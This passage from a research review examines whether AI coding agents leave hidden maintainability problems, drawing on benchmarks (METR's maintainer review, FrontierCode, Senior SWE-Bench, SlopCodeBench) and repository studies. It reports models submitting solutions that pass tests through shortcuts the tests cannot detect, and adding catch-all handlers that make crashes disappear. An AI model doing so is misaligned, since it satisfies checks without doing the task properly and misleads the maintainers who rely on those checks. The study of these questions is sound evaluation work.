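| Reusing what the project already has | 31.9% |
| Adding behaviour without special cases | 41% |
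| Keeping clear ownership of changing data | 58.7% |

Each row covers only two or three projects, and the low rates can come from code that doesn't work as well as from bad design. For dependencies, only 2 of 46 attempts passed, but in at least 34 of the 44 failures the program didn't compile or failed its functional tests. Zhu and colleagues count 64 purely structural failures in total and place 54 of them in other projects, which leaves at most 10 for dependencies.

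Those 64 failures are the result most relevant to hidden decay. They make up 13.3% of all 483 attempts, but 27% of the 239 that passed the functional tests. In each, the solution worked but took a shortcut that the tests couldn't detect. The models could not compile or run anything, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a write-run-fix loop would make such shortcuts more or less common.

How serious a shortcut is depends on whether the probe's preferred design is really better. In the duplicated filter rules, the risk is easy to see. A weaker case is a task that extends a function named `add` to four numeric types. Seventeen setups wrote a separate one-line function for each type and failed, because the probe requires one generic definition:

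```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

This version is shorter and needs no change for a fifth type. It also accepts two pieces of text and joins them, whereas the four separate functions would reject that input. A reasonable programmer could prefer either design.

Some probes also depend on the names used in the code. The one for text filters searches for particular function names, such as `std::stoi`, and another looks for a new type with a name like `SortView`, so a good design that used different names might fail. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each probe on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but they wrote those examples themselves and report no results for human programmers.

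Maintainers could judge whether the rejected designs are acceptable, and a second step like CodeThread's could measure how much harder they make later changes. In that step, an agent would get the same new request for a solution that passed the probe and for one that failed. For the text filters, the request could be a new validation rule, which an agent might easily add in one place and forget in the other. For `add`, it could be a fifth numeric type, which would take one more line with the separate functions.

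## What human reviewers say about code that passes

In an open-source project, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. They have to look after the code later, so they judge more than its behaviour. Their decisions can reveal problems that tests and static measures miss, though a decision also depends on who makes it.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

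In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass their tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the reviewers maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

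METR kept the procedure close to an ordinary review. The maintainers read each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and if they rejected it, they gave their main reason. Nobody had asked the agents to write proper tests, so METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

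The maintainers reviewed several patches from different models for the same issue, which could have made their reviews harsher or more lenient over time. METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

The study counts a patch that failed the automated tests as rejected, which is reasonable only if good code rarely fails them. Maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and for one issue they found that a valid patch had failed the tests. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) links this reversal to contamination and errors in the benchmark. But correcting for the estimated error rate hardly changed METR's results.

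### Why METR divides by 68%

METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted 32 of them, about 68%. To correct for reviewers rejecting code that had once been merged, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, since all the human patches pass the tests.

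On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from the two figures. If T is the average share of issues for which a model's patch passes the tests, and A is the share for which a maintainer also accepts it, then

T − A = 34.9 and T − A/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives A × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so A is about 22.7 and T about 57.6.

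| Share of issues | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Maintainer also accepts it | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

The maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human ones. After the adjustment, the shortfall is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

METR also converted the gap into task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on issues that take a person about 50 minutes if success is judged by the tests, or about 8 minutes if it is judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the difference is large but unsure of its exact size.

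The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which are part of the projects' history. If that made them more generous, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

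Maintainers' fussiness about details could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being ready. They rated the human patches 90% ready on average, so the rejected ones mostly needed small changes. METR then counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, even if the maintainer had rejected it. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

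### Bugs and poor structure among the rejections

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- Code quality: the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
- Broken code elsewhere: the patch resolves the issue but damages another part of the project.
- Core functionality: the patch doesn't properly resolve the issue.

Better tests would have caught the broken code and the missing functionality, so only the code-quality rejections point to problems that no test of behaviour could find. Because the 24.2 points include ordinary bugs, they would overstate hidden structural problems. Sorting the rejections by reason can understate those problems, because a patch that is both wrong and badly written may count only as wrong.

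Maintainers raised all of these objections, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. An earlier, smaller study, METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, describes reviewers' objections in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

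Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting, linting or type problems. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one had a fault in its core functionality. So "not mergeable" often meant that the patch's tests or documentation were inadequate, and only two of the four had defects that make the code itself hard to maintain. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task.

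One task from this study shows what a reader can notice and a test can't. The agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji in two. It finds the breaks between characters, and then its code continues roughly like this:

```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

The count is always at least 1, so the branch can never run. It doesn't affect the output, but a later reader has to work out that it is useless. The function also checks the types of its three arguments, which the human version doesn't do.

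The March study improved on the earlier one by using real maintainers, more models and a human baseline, but its tasks were much smaller. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR's main reservation about its March result is that the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually receive comments and revise their patches, and METR expects feedback or better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The study therefore shows that a test score is a poor estimate of how much finished work an agent delivers unaided, but not that agents can't write code maintainers would accept.

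The review was also less realistic than it looks. Projects normally run continuous integration, which means automatic checks on every proposed change, but METR couldn't run it on such old versions. The maintainers had no linter or test results and relied on METR's statement that the patches had passed. The issues were old, and all the patches came from one benchmark and one harness. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the agents, significantly upgraded that harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind current ones.

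METR had no comparison group of agents that couldn't run code, which is the most important gap in its evidence on the write-run-fix loop. Without one, we can't tell from the maintainers' objections to code that passed its tests whether running the tests made that code better or worse.

### Review criteria written in advance

Repeating such a review for every new model would take a lot of maintainers' time. In FrontierCode, the benchmark on which Kadam tested a length-controlled judge, maintainers write down their criteria once, and the benchmark then applies them automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

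They marked every criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one that would stop a merge, such as correct behaviour or a limit on which files the patch may change. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability and style. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Otherwise,

score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all criteria).

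A well-structured patch with one bug scores 0, and so does a correct patch that edits a forbidden file. A low average can therefore come from bugs, poor quality or both.

Ordinary hidden tests check most of the behaviour. Where a good solution might use different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to the solution, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`. A model also judges the code-quality criteria, following the maintainer's written instructions, so no person reads the patch.

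FrontierCode also checks the tests that the agent writes by running them on the old code, where they should fail. For example, a test that a child pays 5 on a Tuesday passes on the version of the museum function without a weekend charge, so it provides no evidence that the charge works. A test that an adult pays 12 on a Saturday correctly fails on that version. The check is useful but easy to satisfy by accident, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it tests.

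Scope checks limit the files a patch may touch, the number of lines it may change, or the part of a file it may edit. They stop an agent from rewriting unrelated code. A tight limit could also favour poor structure, because adding two special cases to the museum function changes fewer lines than rewriting it around `base` and `extra`. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the maintainer allowed a reasonable amount of refactoring.

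### The LOG_WARNING example

One FrontierCode task shows how two patches can behave alike and still differ in how well they would survive a later change. The task concerns a C++ project in which many places print a warning. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error (the output channel for messages about problems), and use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wants this:

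```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Most users should not do it.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Most users should not do it.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the patch from Opus 4.8 will send the first line of the warning to the file and the rest to the screen. No test of the present behaviour can distinguish the two versions. Their cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the same, so most static measures would also fail to show the difference.

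The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch from Opus 4.8 scores 0. Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment, especially in a project that never intends to redirect its warnings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of blocking criteria and the weight of each criterion are subjective. To test the criteria, each author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid one that differs from the reference. The criteria need revision if the bad solution passes or the valid one fails.

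Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent called Devin and uses the benchmark in its marketing, for instance in *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026). When FrontierCode launched, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the criteria are fair. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes a separate implementation of FrontierCode with 132 tasks. Running the agents independently helps check Cognition's scores, but not the criteria.

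### FrontierCode scores in late 2026

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, made the benchmark harder. It draws on more projects, its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1. These are the best scores for five of the models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
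| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The scores are lower because the test is harder, and much of the added difficulty has little to do with structure. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. An agent that misses the other places leaves a functional error behind, however clean its code is. The harness can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, models on that version ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

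In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Audits had often found edge cases that the merged change overlooked. Like METR's baseline, this suggests that merged human code would not always pass a careful second review. A model that scores 45.5% therefore falls short of a standard that many real contributions would also fail to meet.

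### What counts as a tasteful solution

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* separates correctness from quality more clearly. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with short requests written the way a colleague might phrase them. A solution has to get through six gates:

| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Verifiers | Whether the program passes tests written in advance |
| Validation | Whether it passes further tests that an agent adapts to the particular solution |
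| Rubric | Whether it meets criteria written for the task |
| Bloat | Whether it adds too much code |
| Codebase practice | Whether it follows the project's style, patterns and choice of libraries |
| Relative taste | How its quality compares with an expert's solution |

A basic solve passes the verifiers and validation, while a tasteful solve passes all six gates. For codebase practice and relative taste, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each grade the patch, and the benchmark averages their grades. An average above 2 out of 5 passes, so a patch that fails should have a fairly obvious weakness.

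Every tasteful solve is also a basic solve, so dividing one rate by the other gives the share of working solutions that pass the quality gates. The leaderboard showed these results in late November 2026:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Tasteful share of basic solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
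| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |

Even for the top model, more than a third of the working solutions fail at least one quality gate. This is better evidence of hidden quality problems than METR's gap or a FrontierCode score, since the solutions have already passed two sets of behavioural tests. It still depends on the two judges being right. Snorkel AI calibrated them against human reviewers, but Kadam's review showed that language models' ratings of code can agree poorly with people's.

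A regrading in July 2026 is a reason to treat these scores with caution. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 with 56.8% basic solves and 15.9% tasteful ones. About three weeks later, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) lists 29.5% tasteful solves for the same model, although its basic rate had fallen to 52.6%. The share of GPT-5.5's working solutions that counted as tasteful doubled from 28% to 56%, while Claude Fable 5's rose only from 63% to 65%.

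Between the two releases, Snorkel AI replaced its single judge with the present panel, partly to counter any bias a judge might have toward models from its own company. Such a bias could explain why GPT-5.5 gained so much more than Fable 5, but the cause is uncertain because the set of tasks and the number of runs also changed, and the effort settings may have. The switch to a panel alone lowered scores by about 4% on average.

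Small differences in rank mean little. In the July results, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 33 tasteful solves on the 95 tasks that counted, but all three had tasteful solves on only 13 of the same tasks. In November, Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.1 by four or five tasks.

### Disagreement, local convention and changing standards

No patch in METR's study had two independent reviewers. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them at random, and Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers of the same project would disagree today. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest gap may be larger because the models wrote worse code for that project or because its maintainer was stricter than the others.

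The 68% baseline is also only a rough measure of disagreement. Reviewers saw those human patches without the original discussion, and the projects' standards may have changed since the patches were merged. Some rejections may have been correct because the code should never have been merged.

Many of a reviewer's objections are specific to the project. stdlib-js has about 8 million lines and hundreds of contributors, so consistent documentation is very important there. METR notes that many other software projects have looser requirements, and the same patch might be fine in one of those. Such objections are still more than taste, because a maintainer knows which helper functions already exist and which parts of the project are about to change, and both directly affect maintainability. But a rejection rate from three mature Python projects can't be generalized to all software.

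A reviewer's objection is partly a prediction about later changes to the code. The maintainer who objects to `std::cerr` expects somebody to change `LOG_WARNING()` one day, but neither METR's study nor the two benchmarks included any follow-up on whether such changes came or how much trouble they caused. In experiments with follow-on tasks, Trivedi and Schmitt found that Claude Code was about as successful on messy code as on clean code. Some objections might therefore not matter to an agent, though they may matter far more to a person who has to read the code.

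Standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. METR mentions this as a limit of its study, and in 2025 it had already raised the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, though it thought this somewhat unlikely. Maintainers could also become stricter if they receive so many plausible patches that they have less time for each. A written rubric keeps scores comparable across models, but those scores will still reflect what its writers preferred in 2026, even if their projects' standards change.

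## What repositories show after AI-written code is merged

Once a maintainer merges a change, the project's history records who edits it later, how soon, and whether anyone removes it. Researchers can therefore look there for the later problems that reviewers predict. Repositories are poorly suited to studying the write-run-fix loop, because a commit may name the assistant that helped write it but almost never records whether the model ran the code, how many repairs followed, or what the first draft looked like. Repository studies mostly compare AI-written code with human-written code, rather than code from a loop with code from a single attempt.

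### Five agents compared with people

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan tracked commits for 90 days after each merge, including reverts, which undo an earlier change.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median changed lines | Reverted within 90 days |
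|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Codex's pull requests had half the odds of being reverted that people's did (odds ratio 0.50), while Devin's had somewhat higher odds (1.31). The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. A single figure for "AI code" therefore depends on which agents are in the sample. At these rates, about 7.7% of all the agents' merged pull requests ended in a revert, which looks better than the human figure. Without Codex, it would be about 13%, which looks slightly worse.

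The revert figures are rough. Kraishan searched later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for revert-like messages, so a commit that undid something else in that file would apparently count too. The human sample comes from 810 projects where agents also work. Those projects contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, but the revert figures cover 23,248, so more than half come from other projects, whose maintainers may revert code more or less readily.

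For structure, Kraishan analysed the added lines in 8,933 pull requests and reported Cliff's delta:

δ = P(agent's value is higher) − P(agent's value is lower),

for a randomly chosen agent pull request and a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and anything between −0.147 and 0.147 conventionally counts as negligible. For the density of risky security patterns, the agents range from −0.03 to +0.05. Codex adds fewer TODO notes and overlong lines than people do (δ = −0.19, a small effect), and the other agents are close to people. Claude Code's additions reach a median of four levels of nesting, against three for everyone else, but its pull requests are also much longer and have more chances to contain a deeply nested line.

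Size distorts the churn measure even more. Kraishan divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines in the whole pull request, then multiplies the result by 100. One later commit gives a 52-line pull request a churn of 1.9 and a 495-line one a churn of 0.2. Claude Code's median is 0.5 and the human median is 5.3, a tenfold gap that the difference in size could produce by itself. The difference between Claude Code and people in the number of later commits was negligible.

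### What the human filter removes

Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's revert rate therefore covers the minority of its pull requests that a person had already accepted. Users may also discard weak attempts before they open a pull request, and the project has no record of those attempts.

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) looked at problems on both sides of this filter. They found 230 commits that fixed a problem the developer blamed on an AI tool, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and 453 exchanges in shared ChatGPT conversations where the model had made a visible mistake. They also interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They derived 87 types of issue from these sources. Functional errors make up 38.8% of the cases and build errors about a quarter. The list also includes structural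 problems, such as duplicated or unneeded code, overengineered solutions and drift from a project's original architecture.

A fundamentally wrong algorithm or strategy appears in 54 of the exchanges (12%) but only 7 of the commits (3%). Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The counts don't measure how common any problem is in AI-written code, because the sample includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and mentioned.

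The conversations also preserve the sequence of repairs, which commits usually don't. In one conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT for a program to extract information from images of receipts. Whenever a line had a new format, the model patched its regular expression instead of designing a more robust parser, and later patches caused runtime errors. In another, the program had to restore stress marks in a text, but it treated the marks as punctuation and split words around them. The model kept patching the spacing and word matching without fixing that mistake.

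These conversations are in effect write-run-fix loops with a person in place of the harness, and the repairs pile up much as they do in the museum example. They show that this can happen in practice, but not how often, because the researchers selected conversations in which the model apologised.

### Human code from the same projects

A fairer comparison pairs each piece of AI-written code with similar human code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for developers' comments crediting a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, plus 7,471 whole files, with human code of similar length from the same project and in the same language. The human code dates from before the project's first known AI-assisted commit.

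Many of the differences in structure were statistically significant, but with so much data even tiny differences are. Nearly all were small when measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The most notable difference in class design was the slightly deeper inheritance of human-written C++ classes (0.22 standard deviations). A merged AI-written function is thus about as complex as a human-written function of the same length. Because the functions were matched by length, the comparison can't show whether the model needed more lines than a person would have for the same job.

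Surprisingly, 27.6% of the human-written lines were duplicates, compared with only 14.3% of the AI-written lines. The detector may have compared the sampled code only with other sampled code, in which case it would not have counted an AI-written function that copied a helper from elsewhere in the project. That would also explain why Mao and colleagues worried that using two human controls per AI sample would inflate the human figure, although the result held with one control.

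AI-written code also received more edits over the following 90 days, most of them in a minority of commits. The difference could mean that AI-written code needed more maintenance, but it could also come from how the researchers chose the human-written code for comparison. They deliberately took it from periods when a project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly, and code from a quiet period would probably receive fewer edits whoever wrote it.

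Google's tools record authorship as developers write, so it can identify AI-written code without relying on comments. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses these records for 3.52 million changes between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI-written share of code in major languages rose from 29% to 69%.

In C++, AI-written functions had a median of 11 lines, compared with 15 for human-written ones, and both had a median complexity of 3. Warnings about maintainability and readability were 1.08 times as frequent in AI-written code. The entire excess comes from a category named "interface and coupling burden". Two checks make up 99% of that category, one on which header files the code includes and one on definitions inside headers, so most of the excess reflects minor header-file issues rather than serious design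 problems. Warnings about complex control flow were slightly less frequent in AI-written code than in human code.

One difference in design is that AI-written code contained about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to the standard library, so it more often contains its own code for work that a shared function could do. In the `forge` program in *SlopCodeBench*, the agent similarly replaced a library with its own loop.

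In the Google data, AI-written changes failed to build before the merge about 1.3 times as often as human ones and received 1.92 times as many review comments that had to be resolved. Part of the extra review work probably comes from size, since the median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human one had 33. After the merge, developers reverted AI-written changes at about 0.9 times the human rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers catch the serious errors.

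*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, also found no sign that agents' commits introduce more defects than people's. It links each bug fix to an earlier change by file and timing rather than by the faulty lines, so it could miss a moderate difference.

### How long the problems stay

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked individual problems instead of whole changes. They collected 302,600 commits that name one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 GitHub projects, and ran static analysers on the affected files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Those commits introduced 484,366 issues in total, an average of 17.5 each.

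Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues. The most common was an exception handler that catches errors of every kind, often without reporting them. Most of the frequent smells are local, such as unused variables, and are weak evidence of how a program is organised.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the project's latest version. The share hardly depends on age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If maintainers fixed issues at a steady pace, fewer of the older ones should remain, so perhaps they fix them early or not at all.

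Some of the issues may also never have reached the main version. The researchers searched every branch of a project for AI commits, including branches that developers may have abandoned, but checked only the latest revision for remaining issues. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the code around it, so the 77.3% that disappeared were not all fixed deliberately.

The same commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). The counting method favours removals, because a new issue counts only if it sits on a changed line, while any issue that disappears counts as fixed. The study also has no human comparison group, and issues in human-written code might survive just as often, so the 22.7% survival rate isn't evidence that AI-written code ages badly.

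Running the code should reveal some of the issues, such as the 23,856 undefined variables or references that the analysers flagged. In the web-crawling tool Firecrawl, Devin passed an undefined variable named `cache`, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Any run that reached that line would have crashed, so presumably no test had reached it before the commit.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

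Studies of single commits can miss gradual changes across a whole codebase. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. Most adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

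Their method is called difference-in-differences. Comparing adopters before and after adoption would mix Cursor's effect with everything else that changed, and comparing adopters with other projects would mix it with differences that already existed. The method therefore compares the changes:

effect = (change in adopters) − (change in similar projects without Cursor).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warnings grow by 50% in the adopting projects and by 15% in the others over the same months. The estimated effect is 1.50/1.15 ≈ 1.30, or 30% more warnings. (It is a ratio because the researchers use logarithms, which turn ratios into differences.)

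The comparison is valid only if, without Cursor, the adopters would have developed like the comparison projects. This assumption, known as parallel trends, can't be tested directly, but He and colleagues found that the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Something else could still have changed at the time of adoption. For example, a team might install Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would add complexity whatever tool the team used.

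| Outcome | Average change due to adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain in speed was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher.

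Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows, even if the new code is as clean as the old. In a second analysis that accounts for this growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%, compared with 41.6% in the first. The 9% figure is the better estimate of how much more complex the code itself became.

The second analysis also suggests that complexity slows later work. According to the paper, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added the next month by 64.5%. That figure appears to be a calculation error, because the coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale gives a reduction of 1 − 2^(−0.718) ≈ 39%. By the same formula, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22%, which is not enough to cancel the initial gain. He and colleagues think that many developers also became frustrated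 with Cursor and used it less.

Comparing projects by when they adopted Cursor gives a rough test of the write-run-fix loop. Cursor released its agent features, which let a model run commands and tests, in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025. He and colleagues separately analysed projects that adopted Cursor before and after these dates, and the main results didn't change. Early adopters could switch to the agent later, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that a tool that can run code leaves a codebase in a very different state from one that can't.

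The results may understate Cursor's effect compared with using no AI, since many of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT. The models Cursor used at the time are also several generations old now.

### GitClear's figures on duplication and refactoring

The most widely repeated figures come from GitClear, a company that sells analytics on developers' work. Its June 2026 report, written with GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main changes over that period:

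| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Moved code, a sign of refactoring | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for over a year | −74% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |

These are company data showing a trend, with no comparison group. Other changes after 2023 could have contributed to the trend, including changes in software development and in the sample's mix of projects and developers.

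Moved code reportedly fell by 70%, but AI-assisted commits make up only a quarter of the total. If those commits were of average size and moved no code, while all other commits stayed the same, moved code would fall by 25%. So either GitClear's count misses a lot of AI use, AI-assisted commits are much larger than others, or developers have also been refactoring less in code they write themselves.

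The share of moved code can also fall because other changes increase. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises an earlier analysis in which moved code fell from 25% of all changed code in 2021 to less than 10%. If a team keeps moving 25 lines a week while its weekly total rises from 100 changed lines to 250, the share drops from 25% to 10% even though the team refactors as much as before. The same could apply to the 2026 figure if it is also a share.

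The evidence on duplication conflicts. GitClear reports a large increase, He and colleagues found no significant change after projects adopted Cursor, and Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI-written code. The three studies define duplicates differently, and only the Cursor study compares how whole projects changed with and without a particular tool. This evidence does not establish that AI causes a large general increase in duplication, though such an increase remains possible in projects where agents write most of the code.

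The figure on hidden errors has more support. Liu and colleagues found that catch-all exception handlers were the most common smell in the commits they analysed, and Mao and colleagues found that exception-handling problems made up a larger share of security warnings in AI-written code than in human code. In the CodeThread experiment, changed error handling was also one of the few properties associated with later failure. A catch-all handler is an easy way to make a crash trace disappear, so the write-run-fix loop could plausibly lead models to add one. Testing that would require the sequence of repairs behind each commit, which the repositories don't keep.

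## Do more capable models write cleaner code?

Most of the AI-written code in the repository studies comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The newer models pass more tests, but two comparisons that include them differ on whether their code is also cleaner. On Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard, several recent models write more tangled code than GPT-5.5. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen models, maintainability rises almost in step with capability.

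### Newer models on SlopCodeBench

The leaderboard listed 34 runs in November 2026. The table below ranks 14 of them, including the top nine, by isolated solve rate. This is the share of checkpoints where the program passes all the new tests at that checkpoint. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Isolated solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
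| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra-high | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra-high | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra-high | 28.1% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra-high | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra-high | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
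| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra-high | 24.0% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The top nine runs are almost tied on correctness, with a gap of only nine of the 196 checkpoints between first and last, but their erosion ranges from 0.47 to 0.75.

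Code from OpenAI's models became cleaner up to GPT-5.5, then less clean. At high effort and with the same prompt, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. It then rose to 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 0.75 for GPT-6 Sol, even though both ran at extra-high effort. For Anthropic's Opus models, erosion rose from 0.70 in version 4.5 to 0.76 in version 4.7, and was 0.70 or 0.50 in version 5.5, depending on effort.

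Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.26 gap in erosion between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion in GPT-5.5's run has a standard deviation of 0.20 across checkpoints. If we treat the 36 problems as independent, the run's average has a standard error of roughly 0.20/√36 ≈ 0.03.

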